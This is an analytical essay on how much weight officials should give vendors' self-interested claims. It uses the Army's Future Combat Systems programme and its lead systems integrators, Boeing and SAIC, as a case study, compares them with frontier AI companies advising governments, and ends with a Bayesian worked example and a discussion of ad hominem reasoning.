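# Discounting vendors' claims: the Future Combat Systems contractors and frontier AI companies

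## What is a lead systems integrator, and what does it mean to discount a vendor's claim?

A defence official deciding whether to buy a new technology needs to know what it can do, what it will cost and when it will be ready. The people who know most about this usually work for the company selling it. They have run the tests and seen the failures, but they also profit if the official believes them. The official has to decide how much weight to give their claims, because accepting them without question may mean paying for something that never works, and dismissing them may leave the government unprepared for a technology that does.

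US officials have faced this problem with two quite different groups of companies. In the 2000s, Boeing and Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a technology contractor, helped the Army define and manage Future Combat Systems (FCS), a very large weapons programme, while also being paid to develop it. Today a handful of companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tell governments what their systems can do now and will soon be able to do. FCS ended badly, so an official who remembers it has some reason to be wary of confident technology companies. Whether that wariness should extend to AI companies depends on what went wrong in FCS and how similar the two groups are.

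### Future Combat Systems

FCS was the largest acquisition programme the US Army had ever planned, according to *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), a history that the Army commissioned from the research organisation RAND after the programme ended. The Army wanted to equip whole brigades, formations of several thousand soldiers, with new vehicles, robots, drones and sensors that would share information over a wireless network. In 2007 the plan comprised 14 major systems and the network. The Army intended to equip 15 brigades, about a third of its active force, according to *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The Army had considered 18 systems, cut them to 14 in 2003 because it could not afford them all, restored all 18 in its 2005 plan and returned to 14 in 2007.

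FCS grew out of the Army's wish to deploy faster. In October 1999 General Eric Shinseki, then the Army's Chief of Staff, set out a plan for lighter forces, with the goal of deploying a brigade in four days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) “Spin-Outs” and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)*. Vehicles light enough to be flown to a war cannot carry the armour of a tank. The Army expected the network to make up the difference, because soldiers who knew where the enemy was could act first. If the network fell short, the crews would be left in thinly protected vehicles. FCS therefore depended heavily on software. GAO gave estimates that software would control 95 percent of the performance of FCS and that the programme needed 63 million lines of code, more than three times the amount for the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft.

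Full development began in May 2003, with an estimated cost of $77.8 billion and a first operational unit due in December 2010. RAND found that by the end of 2007 the expected date had slipped to August 2015 and the estimated cost had risen to $113.2 billion, also in 2003 dollars. In April 2009 Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, announced that he would cancel the vehicles, and in June the Defense Department cancelled the whole programme. The Army had spent around $14 billion by then. Gates doubted that the technology was mature or that the vehicle designs reflected the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan. According to GAO, he also objected to a fee structure that gave the government little leverage over costs.

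### How an integrator differs from a prime contractor

In an ordinary weapons purchase, the government decides what it wants and hires a prime contractor, which builds what it can and subcontracts the rest. McElwee and Johnson (2003), in *Lead systems integrator*, called the government and the prime contractor in this arrangement "benign adversaries". McElwee ran the FCS programme at Boeing and Johnson was an Army colonel and project manager, so they wrote as partners in the arrangement meant to replace it.

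A lead systems integrator (LSI) is a contractor that also does part of the customer's work. Depending on the programme, it may help to write the requirements, choose and manage the suppliers, and test the result, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition* (2010). Boeing was the LSI for Future Combat Systems (FCS), with SAIC as its subcontractor, and shared decisions about requirements, suppliers and testing with the Army.

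In an August 2003 press release, Boeing compared the role to that of a "general contractor". The comparison fits the hiring and supervision of other firms. But a general contractor usually builds from plans drawn by the owner's architect, whereas the Army wanted its integrator to help work out what FCS should be. The integrator also stood between the Army and the companies developing the vehicles, which had contracts with Boeing and none with the Army.

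The Defense Department told GAO that this business relationship was typical of major acquisitions. It was right about the payment terms, since most contracts to develop weapons, like the FCS contract, pay for best efforts and reimburse costs even if the product falls short. But GAO maintained that the relationship was not typical, because on other programmes its auditors had not seen a contractor so involved in influencing requirements, defining the solution and then testing it.

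Like FCS, the Coast Guard's fleet modernisation programme, Deepwater, had an integrator, a joint venture of Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin. Congress defined two kinds of integrator in law for the 2006 fiscal year. An integrator "with system responsibility" is a prime contractor that develops a major system but is not expected to do a substantial part of the work itself. An integrator "without system responsibility" performs purchasing functions close to those reserved for government. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Defense Department reviewed 60 contracts and found that 21 met the definition of an integrator without system responsibility. The other 39 met some, but not all, of the conditions for an integrator with system responsibility.

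The Army hired an integrator mainly because it lacked the people to do the job itself. An official on the integrator's side told GAO that the team developing the FCS network had 28 representatives of the integrator for every representative of the Army, and the Army's count included some of its own contractors. On the team for the manned vehicles, which the Army knew more about, the ratio was about 15 to one. These numbers seem to us the clearest sign of how dependent the Army was on the integrator. The Army had few people who could tell whether what they were told about the network, the most important part of FCS, was true.

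McElwee and Johnson described the integrator as an "honest broker" that would seek out the best of industry for each component. The Congressional Research Service reported critics' concerns that an integrator might shape the requirements to suit its own products, favour its own subsidiaries or certify its own work. Both are views about how a company will behave when it advises a customer and sells to it at the same time, and neither is evidence of what Boeing and SAIC did.

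### Frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop the most capable general AI models. These models are computer programs that have learned from enormous quantities of text, code and images. People can use them for many tasks they were not specifically built for, such as writing software, analysing documents or searching code for security flaws.

Governments mostly buy access to these companies' models. Officials use a model through an application much like the public one, or an agency connects its own software to a model running on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers. Some versions are made for government customers, such as ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI introduced in January 2025, and Claude Gov, which Anthropic introduced that June.

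Frontier AI companies also give governments a lot of free information, including test results, predictions about the next few years and advice on legislation. Officials may use it for decisions other than purchases, such as whether to regulate AI or restrict exports of computer chips. A company can therefore gain when officials believe it, even if it sells them nothing, because favourable rules and eager investors are also worth money.

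### Interest-based discounting and other doubts

Interest-based discounting means giving a claim less weight because the claimant gains if others believe it. The claimant can have such an interest without making a sale or a profit. For example, an Army office has an interest in a low cost estimate when its programme will survive only if Congress thinks it is affordable.

People often confuse this kind of doubt with others. We can separate them by imagining the same claim, with the same evidence, coming from someone with a similar record but nothing to gain. Any doubt that remains rests on other reasons. Three such reasons matter here, and FCS has an example of each.

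One reason to discount a claim is a poor track record. In May 2006 independent cost analysts in the Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that FCS would cost 24 to 43 percent more than the Army's programme office had calculated. GAO thought the higher estimate deserved attention because such independent estimates had proved more accurate than those of the armed services, which were typically optimistic. An official can discount an estimate because earlier ones erred in the same direction, without knowing why they did. Self-interest may well explain those errors, in which case the official should take care not to discount the estimate twice, once for the record and again for the motive that produced it.

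Weak evidence is a separate reason to doubt a claim, whoever makes it. Defence policy called for mature technologies at the start of full development, but when the Defense Department approved FCS in 2003, all 49 of the technologies the programme most depended on were immature. Even an engineer with no stake in the programme would have had very little evidence to support a promise that they would work together.

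A claim can also be implausible in itself. The Army planned to develop the whole family of systems and the network in about five and a half years, less time than it typically took to develop a single weapon. Anyone who knew how long earlier weapons had taken had grounds to doubt the plan, whoever proposed it.

Many of the early public doubts about FCS were of these latter kinds and did not depend on Boeing's profits. RAND recounts that GAO raised concerns in 2002, and again a month before the 2003 approval, about the short schedule, the unready technology and the attempt to develop so many things at once.

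As far as RAND's history shows, the schedule came from the Army's leaders, who wanted a unit in the field by the end of the decade. In September 2001 Army planners proposed to bring the start of full development forward from 2006 to 2003, and the merged Boeing and SAIC team won the integrator's role only in March 2002. (Both companies had been competing for the work since 2000, so they were familiar with the discussion.) An official who discounted only the contractors' claims would still have accepted the schedule, the least plausible promise in the programme, because the Army was making it too.

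Unlike discounting on other grounds, interest-based discounting takes almost no technical knowledge. An official who cannot judge a network design can still see who will be paid for it. This makes interest-based discounting most useful to the officials who are least able to check a vendor's claims, but we suspect it also makes it easy to overuse. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to discount a claim only to the extent that the seller would have made the same claim had it been false.

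### Five kinds of vendor claim

How much a buyer should discount a claim because of the seller's interest also depends on what the seller is claiming, and above all on whether the buyer can check it some other way. There are five kinds of claim to distinguish.

- Present capability that anyone can test. An AI company says that a model on public sale can find errors in software. An agency can open an account and give the model some programs whose errors it already knows. Once it has done so, the company's motives hardly matter.

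- Present capability of an unreleased system. An AI company describes what a model can do while only its own staff can use it. The claim is already true or false, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account, or on that of testers whom the company has let in.

- Dated forecast. In its release of August 2003 Boeing said that soldiers would control 18 systems through an integrated network, in a programme that was to reach initial operation in the latter part of the decade. Nobody could test this at the time. The plan that the Defense Department had approved three months earlier included only 14 of the 18 systems in the first round, so part of the forecast rested on equipment that the Army had put off.

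- Cost or schedule promise. McElwee and Johnson gave 2008 as the year in which FCS would equip its first unit and 2010 as the year of initial operational capability. A forecast concerns what a technology will be able to do, while a promise concerns what a seller will deliver, when and at what price. A buyer can write a promise into a contract and attach a penalty to it, which gives the seller a reason to be careful. A best-efforts contract does this only weakly.

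- Warning of danger. Anthropic and OpenAI have both warned that their models might help people with little training to make biological weapons. A warning like this may bring regulation and drive customers away, but it also advertises how powerful the product is, so it is not obvious which way the company's interest runs. FCS offers no example. Its critics worried that the equipment would not work, and its contractors had no occasion to warn anyone that it might work too well.

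## What did Boeing and SAIC control in Future Combat Systems?

The records of Future Combat Systems (FCS) suggest that Boeing and SAIC had much more control over what the Army knew than over what it decided, and that some of the worst decisions, including the schedule, were the Army's own. In a common account of the programme, the Army let the two companies write the requirements, give themselves the work and evaluate the results. Each part of that account is partly true, and if it were the whole story, FCS would be a strong argument for discounting what vendors say.

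### Why the Army wanted an integrator

The Army's combat branches, such as infantry, armour, artillery and aviation, had traditionally written their own requirements and developed their own weapons. FCS officials told GAO that the Army had little success in making these weapons work together afterwards. The Army was also divided between the soldiers who would use a weapon and the officials who managed its development. All these groups had to compromise, and the Army believed that a company could make them do so more easily than one of its own programme offices could.

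The Army also lacked people with the right skills. It knew a good deal about armoured vehicles but much less about software and networks, which explains why it was outnumbered 28 to one on the network team and 15 to one on the vehicle team. Both ratios exclude the people that vehicle and equipment makers sent to these teams, so the Army's share of the members was even smaller.

The Army was short of staff even for work it understood. The Defense Department's civilian workforce shrank by an estimated 38 percent between 1989 and 2002, and much of the loss was in acquisition. If the Army had run each FCS system as a separate programme, each would have needed its own office, and GAO thought the Army would probably have had to fill those offices with contractors anyway. GAO advised officials to treat any proposal to use an integrator as a warning sign that the government may be taking on something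 it cannot manage, though it did not regard using one as a bad idea in itself.

Defence contractors traditionally made much of their profit from production, and Army leaders thought this made them less motivated during development. They expected a company to have more reason to develop the system properly if it earned a good profit on development and had no guarantee of production work. This was a sensible attempt to deal with a contractor's self-interest, but the Army did not stick to it. According to a March 2008 GAO report, the Army announced in April 2007 that it would also hire Boeing to produce the equipment for the first three brigades, about six years before officials were due to decide whether FCS was ready for production. This gave Boeing the usual manufacturer's reason to want production to go ahead.

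RAND's history, *Lessons from the Army Future Combat Systems Program*, calls the decision to use an integrator rational in its broad intent, and many officials and outside organisations supported it in the early 2000s. RAND thought the Army failed by not keeping a strong enough staff of its own to judge how well the integrator was doing.

### Requirements

The Army set the operational requirements for FCS, which state what a force must be able to do, such as how quickly it must reach a war. Boeing, together with its subcontractors and the Army, led the work on the more detailed requirements, which state what this means for the whole set of equipment and for each vehicle, drone or sensor in it. The claim that Boeing wrote the requirements conflates these two levels.

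The Defense Department objected to a draft of GAO's report. In May 2007 David Ahern, a senior acquisition official, wrote that the draft confused the Army's operational requirements with the design specifications that a contractor derives from them. GAO changed its wording, and the published report describes the integrator as refining requirements rather than defining them. But GAO still considered the role unusual. On an ordinary programme the Army would have set the requirements for an individual vehicle itself, whereas on FCS the integrator was heavily involved. The companies were also designing the equipment while others were still developing the technology for it, and Boeing and the Army kept adjusting the requirements as the limits of the technology became clear.

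Ahern's objection was fair, and RAND's account of how the Army wrote the operational requirements supports it. In May 2000 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which managed the early phase jointly with the Army, gave four industry teams $10 million each to develop competing designs. Boeing led one team and added $23.3 million of its own, and SAIC led another and added $12.8 million. The government left these teams to turn its broad aims into detailed ideas about how the brigade would fight, so contractors had real influence before there was an integrator. But in 2002 a new Army organisation at Fort Knox wrote the operational requirements. It drew on the winning proposal from Boeing and SAIC, but most of the detailed entries came from 12 of the Army's own schools and centres.

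These schools made many specific requests, such as that a certain class of drone be able to hover in winds of up to 20 knots. RAND found that the Fort Knox organisation typically put such requests straight into the document, where they technically carried the same weight as requirements for the whole brigade. The Army wanted an integrator partly to overcome its internal divisions, but its requirements already reflected those divisions before full development began.

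The best-documented change to a requirement concerns the weight of the armoured vehicles. In a speech in October 1999, General Shinseki said that future systems should fit the profile of the C-130, a medium-sized transport aircraft that can use rough airstrips. In January 2000 the Army's programme manager told companies that this was the only requirement they could not trade away. DARPA's invitation to bid, issued later that month before any company had signed a contract, added a second, that a combat-ready vehicle must weigh less than 20 tons. RAND found little sign that anybody had seriously checked whether such a vehicle was feasible.

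By 2007 the weight limit was 24 tons, which was too low for the vehicles to carry enough armour. After the Army and Boeing studied the problem together, the Army raised the limit to 29 tons, which meant giving up the C-130 for the larger C-17. GAO reported that the change was partly due to a lightweight armour that had not performed as well as expected. The Army was developing that armour itself, outside Boeing's contract, so this was not simply a contractor loosening its own target.

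GAO was still right to see a danger. It noted that several other technologies were immature, and that if they also fell short, the Army could keep changing requirements to match what was possible, so the programme would continue while delivering less for the money. The Army had the final say on each change, but Boeing and its subcontractors analysed what was feasible. An Army team with very few network engineers could reject a recommendation about the network without being able to explain what was wrong with it.

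The Army's own statements about the C-130 were not entirely reliable either. Lieutenant General Joseph Yakovac, who managed FCS from 2001 to 2003, said in 2009 that the vehicle "was never meant to fly inside of a C-130", at least in one piece, and that the C-130 requirement was a way to keep its weight down. Other former officials gave RAND similar explanations, but some of the Army's prospective users insisted for years that they needed to move the vehicles by C-130. A member of Congress who took the requirement as a description of what the Army expected to build would have been mistaken through no fault of the vendors.

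### Subcontracts and software

Boeing's clearest conflict of interest involved software. Every vehicle, drone and sensor in FCS had to connect through the System of Systems Common Operating Environment (SOSCOE), which GAO likened to a computer operating system such as Windows. The success of FCS depended on SOSCOE. The part of Boeing that served as integrator developed it, with the Army's approval, instead of hiring another company.

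Boeing also developed the Warfighter Machine Interface (WMI), the software that would show soldiers information about the battlefield. As integrator, Boeing held a competition for the work and awarded it to a different unit of Boeing. Its 2003 agreement with the Army allowed this as long as the company put certain safeguards in place. The Army had chosen that type of agreement, which was exempt from the normal procurement regulations, to encourage innovation. After Congress objected to its use for such a large and risky programme, the Army replaced it with a conventional contract, completed in March 2006. The new contract barred Boeing and SAIC from competing for further FCS subcontracts, but Boeing kept the work it already had.

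The arrangement was troubling mainly because it gave the Army reason to doubt Boeing's advice. If SOSCOE had fallen badly behind, the people best placed to tell the Army would have been colleagues of the people responsible. According to GAO, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that reviewed FCS for the government, noted that the government cannot expect contractors to act in its best interest, because this may conflict with their own financial interests. GAO did not report that Boeing had rigged the WMI competition or that another company would have written better software.

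Boeing had less freedom in choosing the rest of the supply chain than an ordinary prime contractor, which normally brings its own suppliers. The Army required it to hold competitions for the next tier of companies and could veto the results. Army officials also helped choose firms much further down, including a fourth-tier subcontractor that was to build a defence against rocket-propelled grenades. The integrator developed none of the hardware. RAND found that it ran the competitions quickly and assembled a diverse set of suppliers. In 2009, GAO listed the Army's insight into subcontractors among the features of FCS worth keeping.

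But the Army's involvement also made it partly responsible when a supplier it had helped choose did badly. Companies that lost a competition were also worse off than usual. They could not challenge the decision through the government's protest procedure, because contractors formally awarded the subcontracts.

Some essential parts of FCS lay outside Boeing's contract. The network relied on new radios and communications equipment from two other programmes, the Joint Tactical Radio System and the Warfighter Information Network-Tactical, both of which ran late. RAND reports that for several years engineers on these programmes were not free to communicate with their colleagues on FCS, because their managers worried that outsiders would learn of technical problems. Boeing was therefore among those not told about problems with this part of the network.

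### Testing

The Army's test command normally runs or monitors a weapon's developmental tests. Later it runs operational tests, in which soldiers use the weapon under realistic conditions. For FCS, the integrator led developmental testing and jointly led the combined test organisation with the Army. Boeing would also recommend the number and type of prototypes to build.

The Army's testers kept their role in operational testing. But a useful operational test depends on thorough earlier developmental tests, and the testers had to rely on Boeing to plan those properly and fix the faults they revealed. Some members of the Army's test community worried that they could not do enough independent testing while working so closely with the company. GAO asked whether the integrator was too involved in testing its own solution.

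GAO was raising a concern about the future, not accusing Boeing of hiding a bad result. Few of the important tests took place. By early 2008 the programme had demonstrated only basic features of the network, such as connecting a limited number of points and passing information between them. According to GAO, the first large-scale trial, with most of the prototypes and a large unit of soldiers, was due in 2012, a year before the decision on production. The Defense Department cancelled FCS in 2009, so we can't know how honestly Boeing would have evaluated its own work.

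The Army arranged some outside checks. In August 2004 the Institute for Defense Analyses warned that Army staff were trying to be Boeing's teammates and the customer's representatives at the same time, and called for independent monitoring of cost, schedule and performance. The programme also used independent review teams, but FCS officials later told RAND that the teams too often lacked the expertise or standing to make a difference, and that many members had worked on FCS or still had ties to it.

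### Who chose the schedule

The Army's first plan, agreed with DARPA in February 2000, was slower. Full development would begin in fiscal 2006, after about six years of preparation. DARPA's director, Frank Fernandez, still said publicly that the programme was high-risk and its schedule aggressive. The Army Science Board, an advisory panel, was more hopeful and thought the technologies were largely available for a start in 2006.

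On 5 September 2001 the Army task force responsible for the transformation proposed to start in 2003 instead, equip the first unit in 2008 and reach initial operational capability in 2010. Shinseki and DARPA's director attended the meeting. By the start of November the Army's chief scientist, with help from experts inside and outside the government, had assessed whether the technologies could be ready in time, and planning for the new dates had begun. This produced the five-and-a-half-year schedule that GAO criticised.

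The dates that McElwee and Johnson gave in 2003 therefore came from the Army. A reader who discounted them because of Boeing's interest would have been right to doubt them, but for the wrong reason.

Boeing and SAIC had both been studying FCS since 2000 and were in a good position to say that the schedule was unrealistic, but they had a financial reason to keep quiet. Boeing's March 2002 agreement was worth $154 million over 18 months. It allowed the government to keep Boeing as integrator for the far more valuable development phase without a new competition, but only if the programme won approval to begin that phase. However, RAND did not find that the companies knew the schedule was impossible. People on both sides described intense pressure to meet Shinseki's date, and many believed it was ambitious but achievable.

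The Army therefore deserves most of the blame for the schedule and for the original weight limit. It also raised expectations that it later found hard to lower. RAND heard a common complaint that the "propaganda campaign" for FCS had promised more than the programme could deliver. The Office of the Secretary of Defense approved the plan even though it broke the department's own policy on mature technology. Boeing and SAIC went along with the plan and profited from it. They also share responsibility for the technical judgements the Army relied on as the programme went on, but it is hard to tell how much, because they and the Army made so many decisions together.

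### How the Army paid

The March 2006 contract was worth $17.5 billion. Of this, $15.2 billion was for expected costs and up to $2.3 billion was the integrator's fee, which is its profit. Roughly half the fee was fixed and paid in yearly instalments. The rest was an incentive fee, which Boeing could earn in stages by meeting criteria attached to nine events between 2006 and 2015.

The fee was a percentage of the cost of the whole contract, including the work Boeing subcontracted. The integrator itself was to do only about $8.7 billion of the work, including work done under the earlier agreement. The total fee under the contract and the earlier agreement could reach $2.7 billion, or roughly 30 percent of the value of the integrator's own work. An analysis within the Office of the Secretary of Defense found this high for a large development programme.

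Because this was a best-efforts contract, Boeing could earn the full fee even if FCS fell short. GAO was more critical of the timing, since Boeing could earn over 80 percent of its fee by the critical design review in 2011, when engineers would confirm that the detailed design was stable. The Army planned to demonstrate what the prototypes could do, singly and together, only after that review. The last of the nine events, the completion of verification in 2015, was worth $19.9 million, less than 2 percent of the incentive fee.

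Problems in weapons programmes tend to appear late. GAO found that development costs for 26 programmes that had completed development had grown by about 28 percent, with almost 20 percentage points of that growth coming after the critical design review. Boeing would thus have collected most of its profit before problems usually appear.

The criteria for the incentive fee mostly covered work done rather than results. For one event worth about $100 million, Boeing had to update an analysis of how effective an FCS force would be, but the criteria did not set a required level of effectiveness. The Army reasonably wanted to reward the integrator for doing early planning and engineering well, because some earlier programmes had spent too little on them. But a company can still complete all its plans on time when the system they describe will not work.

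In 2004 the Army restructured FCS, restoring the systems it had deferred, adding requirements and extending the schedule. It took responsibility for the resulting increases in cost and time, judged Boeing against the new figures and paid the full incentive fee at the next event. According to RAND, this was likely to keep happening because Army officials were involved in so many of the decisions that the integrator could always point to something the government had done, which made it difficult to pay Boeing less than the full fee.

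Under these terms, a pessimistic report from Boeing would not have directly cost it much in fees, but could have cost it a great deal if the report had led Congress or the Defense Department to end the programme. Boeing therefore had an interest in keeping FCS going, as did the Army's leaders, who had staked the future of their service on it. This shared interest made it harder for either partner to act as a check on the other.

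### What less interested offices said

Several offices with no stake in the survival of FCS were more sceptical, starting with the technology. GAO found that all 49 critical technologies were immature in 2003, but testified in June 2009 that 40 percent of them were "nearing maturity" when development began. The two statements are compatible because defence policy required technologies to be mature by then, and nearly mature ones did not qualify. Army officials had expected to bring the others up to standard in about three years. Six years into development, the Army was still doing evaluations to show that several had reached even the minimum level.

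The Under Secretary of Defense who approved the start of development in May 2003 knew that the programme was not ready. He called for a second decision review 18 months later and listed what the Army had to complete by then. According to GAO, that review never occurred. RAND's chronology includes a follow-up in June 2005, but officials described the updates as "administrative", and nobody used them to reconsider the immature technologies. The two accounts differ over whether this was a review, but agree that the Defense Department did not decide again whether FCS should continue.

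In April 2003, before development began, independent cost analysts in the Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that it would cost $24.8 billion in 2003 dollars. The baseline approved the next month used the Army's figure of $18.1 billion. The independent estimate was 37 percent higher, though the two may not have covered the same equipment. After the 2004 restructuring, the Army's figure rose to about $26 billion, slightly more than the analysts had estimated, but by then the programme had also grown.

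The analysts' next estimate, in May 2006, put the combined cost of developing and procuring FCS 24 to 43 percent above the Army's figure. The department was not required to adopt the estimate and did not. In 2007 the Institute for Defense Analyses independently estimated that development alone would cost about $38 billion. Both estimates included higher software costs than the Army's. The Army's estimate of the amount of code rose from 33 million lines at the outset to 63 million in 2007, 95 million in 2008 and more than 114 million in 2009. GAO thought the growth to 95 million made the independent figures more credible. The Army kept its own cost estimate and said it would remove things from FCS if necessary to stay within its development cost limit.

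Boeing's estimates did not help settle the question. As integrator, Boeing had to produce its own, but RAND found that they often closely followed the programme office's. An official who compared the two might have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

Army offices had a similar dispute over running costs. The programme justified the high purchase price of FCS partly by arguing that its brigades would be cheaper to run because their vehicles shared many parts. In 2007 the programme manager's office and the Army's tank command estimated that operating and supporting an FCS brigade would cost 11 percent less than an existing heavy brigade. The office that handles cost estimates for the whole Army estimated that it would cost 21 percent more. RAND did not check either number and traced the gap largely to different assumptions about supplies and overhauls, but the lower estimate came partly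 from the office whose programme it helped to justify.

### How far the cost grew, and why

Only some cost estimates for FCS include expected inflation. Those below are all in constant 2003 dollars, so the differences between them are not due to inflation.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Number of systems | Cost (billions of 2003 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | Army | 14 | 77.2 |
| 2005 | Army | 18 | 119.2 |
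| May 2006 | Independent cost analysts | 18 | 150.5 to 162.7 |
| 2007 | Army | 14 | 113.2 |

The first three figures are the ones GAO used, and the last is from RAND. RAND gives slightly different figures for the Army's first two estimates, $77.8 billion and $120.2 billion. The difference for 2003 is $0.6 billion of military construction.

GAO also mentions a cost increase of 76 percent, "based solely on Army estimates". The rise from $77.2 billion to $119.2 billion is 54 percent, so the 76 percent figure probably compares estimates that include future inflation, as the Army's often-quoted total of $160.9 billion appears to do. The independent range in the table is 26 to 36 percent above the Army's 2005 estimate, so GAO's figure of 24 to 43 percent must also come from a somewhat different comparison.

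The Army explained the cost increase between 2003 and 2005 by saying that it had decided to buy more. The programme office attributed 90 to 95 percent of the growth to changes that the Army had made. According to the breakdown that RAND reproduces, 32 percent of the increase in procurement costs came from systems that the Army had restored, another 32 percent from changes to the brigade's organisation and 19 percent from added capabilities. Only 12 percent came from updated estimates, which put a higher cost on the same purchases.

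The explanation is less convincing for development costs. The restored systems accounted for 38 percent of that increase, but the longer schedule accounted for 35 percent, and experiments and work to mature the technology for another 13 percent. The programme office correctly counted these as changes made by the Army, but the programme had needed them from the start, as GAO had been saying since 2002. When the Defense Department defended the added scope in 2007, GAO replied that some of it was meant to correct shortcomings in the original strategy.

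The 2007 restructuring also makes it hard to believe that extra equipment explains nearly all of the growth in cost. The Army cut FCS from 18 systems to 14, but its cost estimate fell by only about 6 percent, from $120.2 billion to $113.2 billion. That was still 45 percent more than the 2003 estimate for 14 systems. The comparison is not exact, because the Army had changed some of the systems, raised the quantities of others and slowed the rate of purchase, which adds to the cost. Much of the growth probably came from a real expansion of the programme, and a substantial part from excessive optimism in 2003, but the published figures do not allow a precise split.

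The Nunn-McCurdy law requires the armed services to tell Congress when a weapon's unit cost rises beyond certain limits. If the cost rises by 25 percent over the current baseline or 50 percent over the original one, the Secretary of Defense must reassess the programme and certify it to Congress. The department classed nearly all of the growth in FCS's cost as "programmatic adjustments" and set a new baseline, so the Secretary did not have to do either. Boeing kept its full fee through the same reasoning.

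### The cancellation and the limits on integrators

Congress eventually forced the Defense Department to decide whether FCS should continue, change or end, a decision the department had put off. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2007 required a formal review of that question within 120 days of the preliminary design review, which took place in May 2009. Robert Gates had already announced in April that he would cancel the vehicles.

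By that time the Army had used about 60 percent of its planned development money and time to reach the preliminary design stage, leaving 40 percent for what is usually the harder and more expensive part. In June GAO told a Senate subcommittee that the Army could not have carried out FCS within reasonable limits of technology, engineering, time or money, and that nobody had yet demonstrated whether the concept would work. The case against FCS was that its backers had not shown it would work after six years and many billions of dollars. This is a weaker finding than that it could not work, but it was enough to justify stopping.

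Gates's only objection that directly concerned Boeing's position as integrator was to the fee structure, which he called "very unattractive". He also had doubts about the vehicles and complained that the plan had no role for the mine-resistant trucks on which the department had recently spent $25 billion.

Congress had also begun to restrict integrators. The authorization act for fiscal 2007 generally barred a major system's integrator from having a direct financial interest in developing or building any part of that system. Exceptions included work that the Defense Department itself had awarded to the company through competition. The department told GAO that by May 2007 it was writing these limits into its procurement regulations. The act for fiscal 2008 went further and barred the department, starting in October 2010, from awarding a new contract for an integrator's functions on a major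 system to any company that was not already performing them on that system when the act became law.

The first of these rules ordinarily barred an integrator from keeping work like SOSCOE for itself. This addressed what was probably Boeing's most serious conflict of interest. Neither rule would have prevented the Army from setting a weight limit without checking that it was feasible, starting development three years early, or preferring its own cost estimate to a higher one from independent analysts.

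## When does a source's interest make its claim worth less?

Boeing and the Army's own programme office both wanted Future Combat Systems (FCS) to continue. That is a reason to be wary of what each said about it, because an interest can make a source more likely to say something false. An official can't judge how wary to be from the interest alone, but can work it out using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

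### A worked example

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 9, or one chance that a claim is true for every nine that it is false. In this form the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

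Suppose a company tells an official that its software can find serious security flaws in military radios. Before hearing this, the official put the chance at 10 percent. The company would make the claim with a probability of 0.95 if it were true. Because the company wants a contract, it would still make the claim with a probability of 0.80 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.80, or about 1.19. The odds therefore rise from 1:9 to 1.19:9, or a probability of about 12 percent.

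In the same calculation with 1,000 such companies, the software works at 100, and 95 of those make the claim. It does not work at the other 900, but 720 of those make the claim too. The official therefore hears the claim from 815 companies, of which 95 are right.

Now suppose an independent laboratory tests the software, using a test that 90 percent of working products pass and 10 percent of the others do. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it raises the odds that the software works from 1.19:9 to 1.19:1, or about 54 percent. Without the company's claim, a pass would have brought the official to 50 percent, so the claim added about four percentage points.

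If the company were equally likely to make the claim whether it was true or false, the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) calls such evidence "neutral" because it leaves every belief unchanged, so the official would stay at 10 percent. The claim would lower the official's estimate only if the company were more likely to make it when it was false than when it was true, and wanting a sale does not normally have that effect. A company's interest can therefore reduce the weight of its claim to nothing, but it is not evidence that the claim is false.

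One common exception is when the company could easily demonstrate the software but offers only its word. The official may then reasonably become more doubtful than before, because a company with a working product would probably have demonstrated it.

Silence is also evidence. In the example, the company would stay silent with probability 0.05 if the software worked and 0.20 if it did not, so silence has a likelihood ratio of one quarter.

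| What the official observes | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company makes the claim | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 12 percent |
| The company says nothing | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 3 percent |
| Someone with nothing to gain makes the claim | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 51 percent |

If a company usually boasts, its silence is stronger evidence than its boast, provided the official knows that the company would normally speak up. If half of all companies kept quiet about every product to protect secrets, silence would lower the official's belief only from 10 percent to about 9 percent.

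Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, apart from their shared dependence on the truth. An official who multiplied by 1.19 for each of ten press releases from the same company would end up at about 38 percent, despite having learned almost nothing after the first. The laboratory's test would also have a likelihood ratio below 9 if the company had chosen the radios. In FCS, Boeing's cost estimates often followed the programme office's, so their agreement added little evidence.

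Nobody can look up the figure of 0.80, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the probability that the company would make the claim when it was false were only 0.40, the official's belief should rise to 21 percent instead of 12. An official therefore needs to ask what this company would lose by making this particular claim if it were false. The company's wish to sell something is only part of the answer.

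### Is it a fallacy to mention the speaker's interest?

Logic textbooks have traditionally warned against ad hominem arguments, which attack the speaker instead of the claim. Pointing out that someone stands to profit looks like one. On this view, an official should ignore who is speaking and examine the reasons.

In *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), the philosopher Douglas Walton rejected the general rule that a source's interest makes its claim worth less. He argued that an accusation of bias can be a reasonable move in a discussion. It raises a doubt that the speaker has to answer, but does not refute the claim. It becomes a fallacy when a critic uses it to end the discussion, for instance by treating the speaker as so committed to one side that nothing they say could count.

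For Walton, the seriousness of a charge of bias also depends on the kind of conversation. Nobody expects a salesman haggling over a price to be neutral, so calling him biased is hardly a criticism. The charge is more serious against someone who is supposed to give balanced advice. By this standard, Boeing was more open to the charge as the Army's "honest broker" on FCS than it would have been as an ordinary prime contractor.

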